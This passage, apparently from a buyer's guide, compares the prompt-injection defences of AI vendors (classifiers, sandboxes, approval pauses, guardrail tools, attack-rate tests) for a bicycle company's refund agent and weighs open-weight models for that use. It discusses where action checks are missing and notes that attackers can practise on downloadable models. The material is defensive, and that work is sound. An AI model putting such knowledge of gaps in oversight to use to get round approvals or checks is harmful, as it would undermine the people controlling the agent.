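| Source | What it publishes | Usable as it stands | Needs adapting | Not available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Attack rates by surface, sandbox designs | Trained model; scans in the browser and computer use tools; Claude Code's sandbox | Sandbox runtime, screening prompts | Apparently auto mode's action check for API agents; its browser test |
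| OpenAI | Robustness scores, accounts of its defences | Trained model; approval pauses in the SDK; Codex's sandbox | Guardrails library, gpt-oss-safeguard, Codex reviewer policy | GPT-Red; automatic Codex review for API agents |
| Google | A layered design, few rates | Trained model; Agent Compute Engine | Semantic governance policies (preview), CaMeL, refund agent code | Policy Guardian, Action Safety Agent, link rules |
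| Meta | Guardrail results on AgentDojo | PromptGuard 2 | AlignmentCheck, CodeShield | A rate for a finished agent |
| NVIDIA | A sandbox design and its own test | OpenShell's software | A policy for each agent | Sentry without NVIDIA hardware |
| Shared tests | Rates for many models | AgentDojo | Scenarios and judging code from late 2025 | Most of the successful attacks |

Controls outside the model are the easiest to reuse. A refund limit or a firewall works the same way with Claude, GPT or Gemini, and the company can check it in minutes. Attack rates are much harder to reuse, because each was measured on a particular model, harness and set of safeguards. The bicycle company used these rates only to make a shortlist.

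Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all check an agent's outgoing actions in some of their own products, but API customers mostly have to build or buy that check. It is the most important check for a refund agent, because the damage happens when the money leaves the company. It is also the easiest check to replace in an agent with few tools. Anthropic needs a classifier because Claude in Chrome can take almost any action on almost any website. The bicycle company's agent has only one dangerous action, so the company can ask a person to approve it.

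The suppliers offer different things instead. Anthropic gives the most useful figures for choosing a model, and two of its tools include a scan. OpenAI provides more ready-made code for approvals and guardrails. Google's closest substitute is a cloud service, which suits companies that already use Google Cloud. Meta and NVIDIA provide parts that work with other suppliers' models.

#### Using an open-weight model

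If the bicycle company ran an open-weight model on its own servers, it would not get an API provider's classifiers and would have to set up every safeguard itself. It could still use PromptGuard 2, OpenShell and the same refund limits, and OpenAI's Guardrails library supports third-party models.

An open-weight model has advantages for testing. It changes only when the company replaces it, so test results stay valid longer. The company can run as many attacks as its hardware allows without paying per token, and with enough skill it can train the model against the attacks that worked. The 95 public attacks from Gray Swan's late-2025 competition are also more useful for testing an open-weight model, because they succeeded against one, Qwen3 VL.

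However, an attacker can download the same model and practise on it privately. Some open-weight models, such as DeepSeek V3.1 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, have also done badly in Gray Swan's tests. A company that uses such a model should assume that some injections will succeed, and give the agent only permissions whose misuse the company could tolerate.
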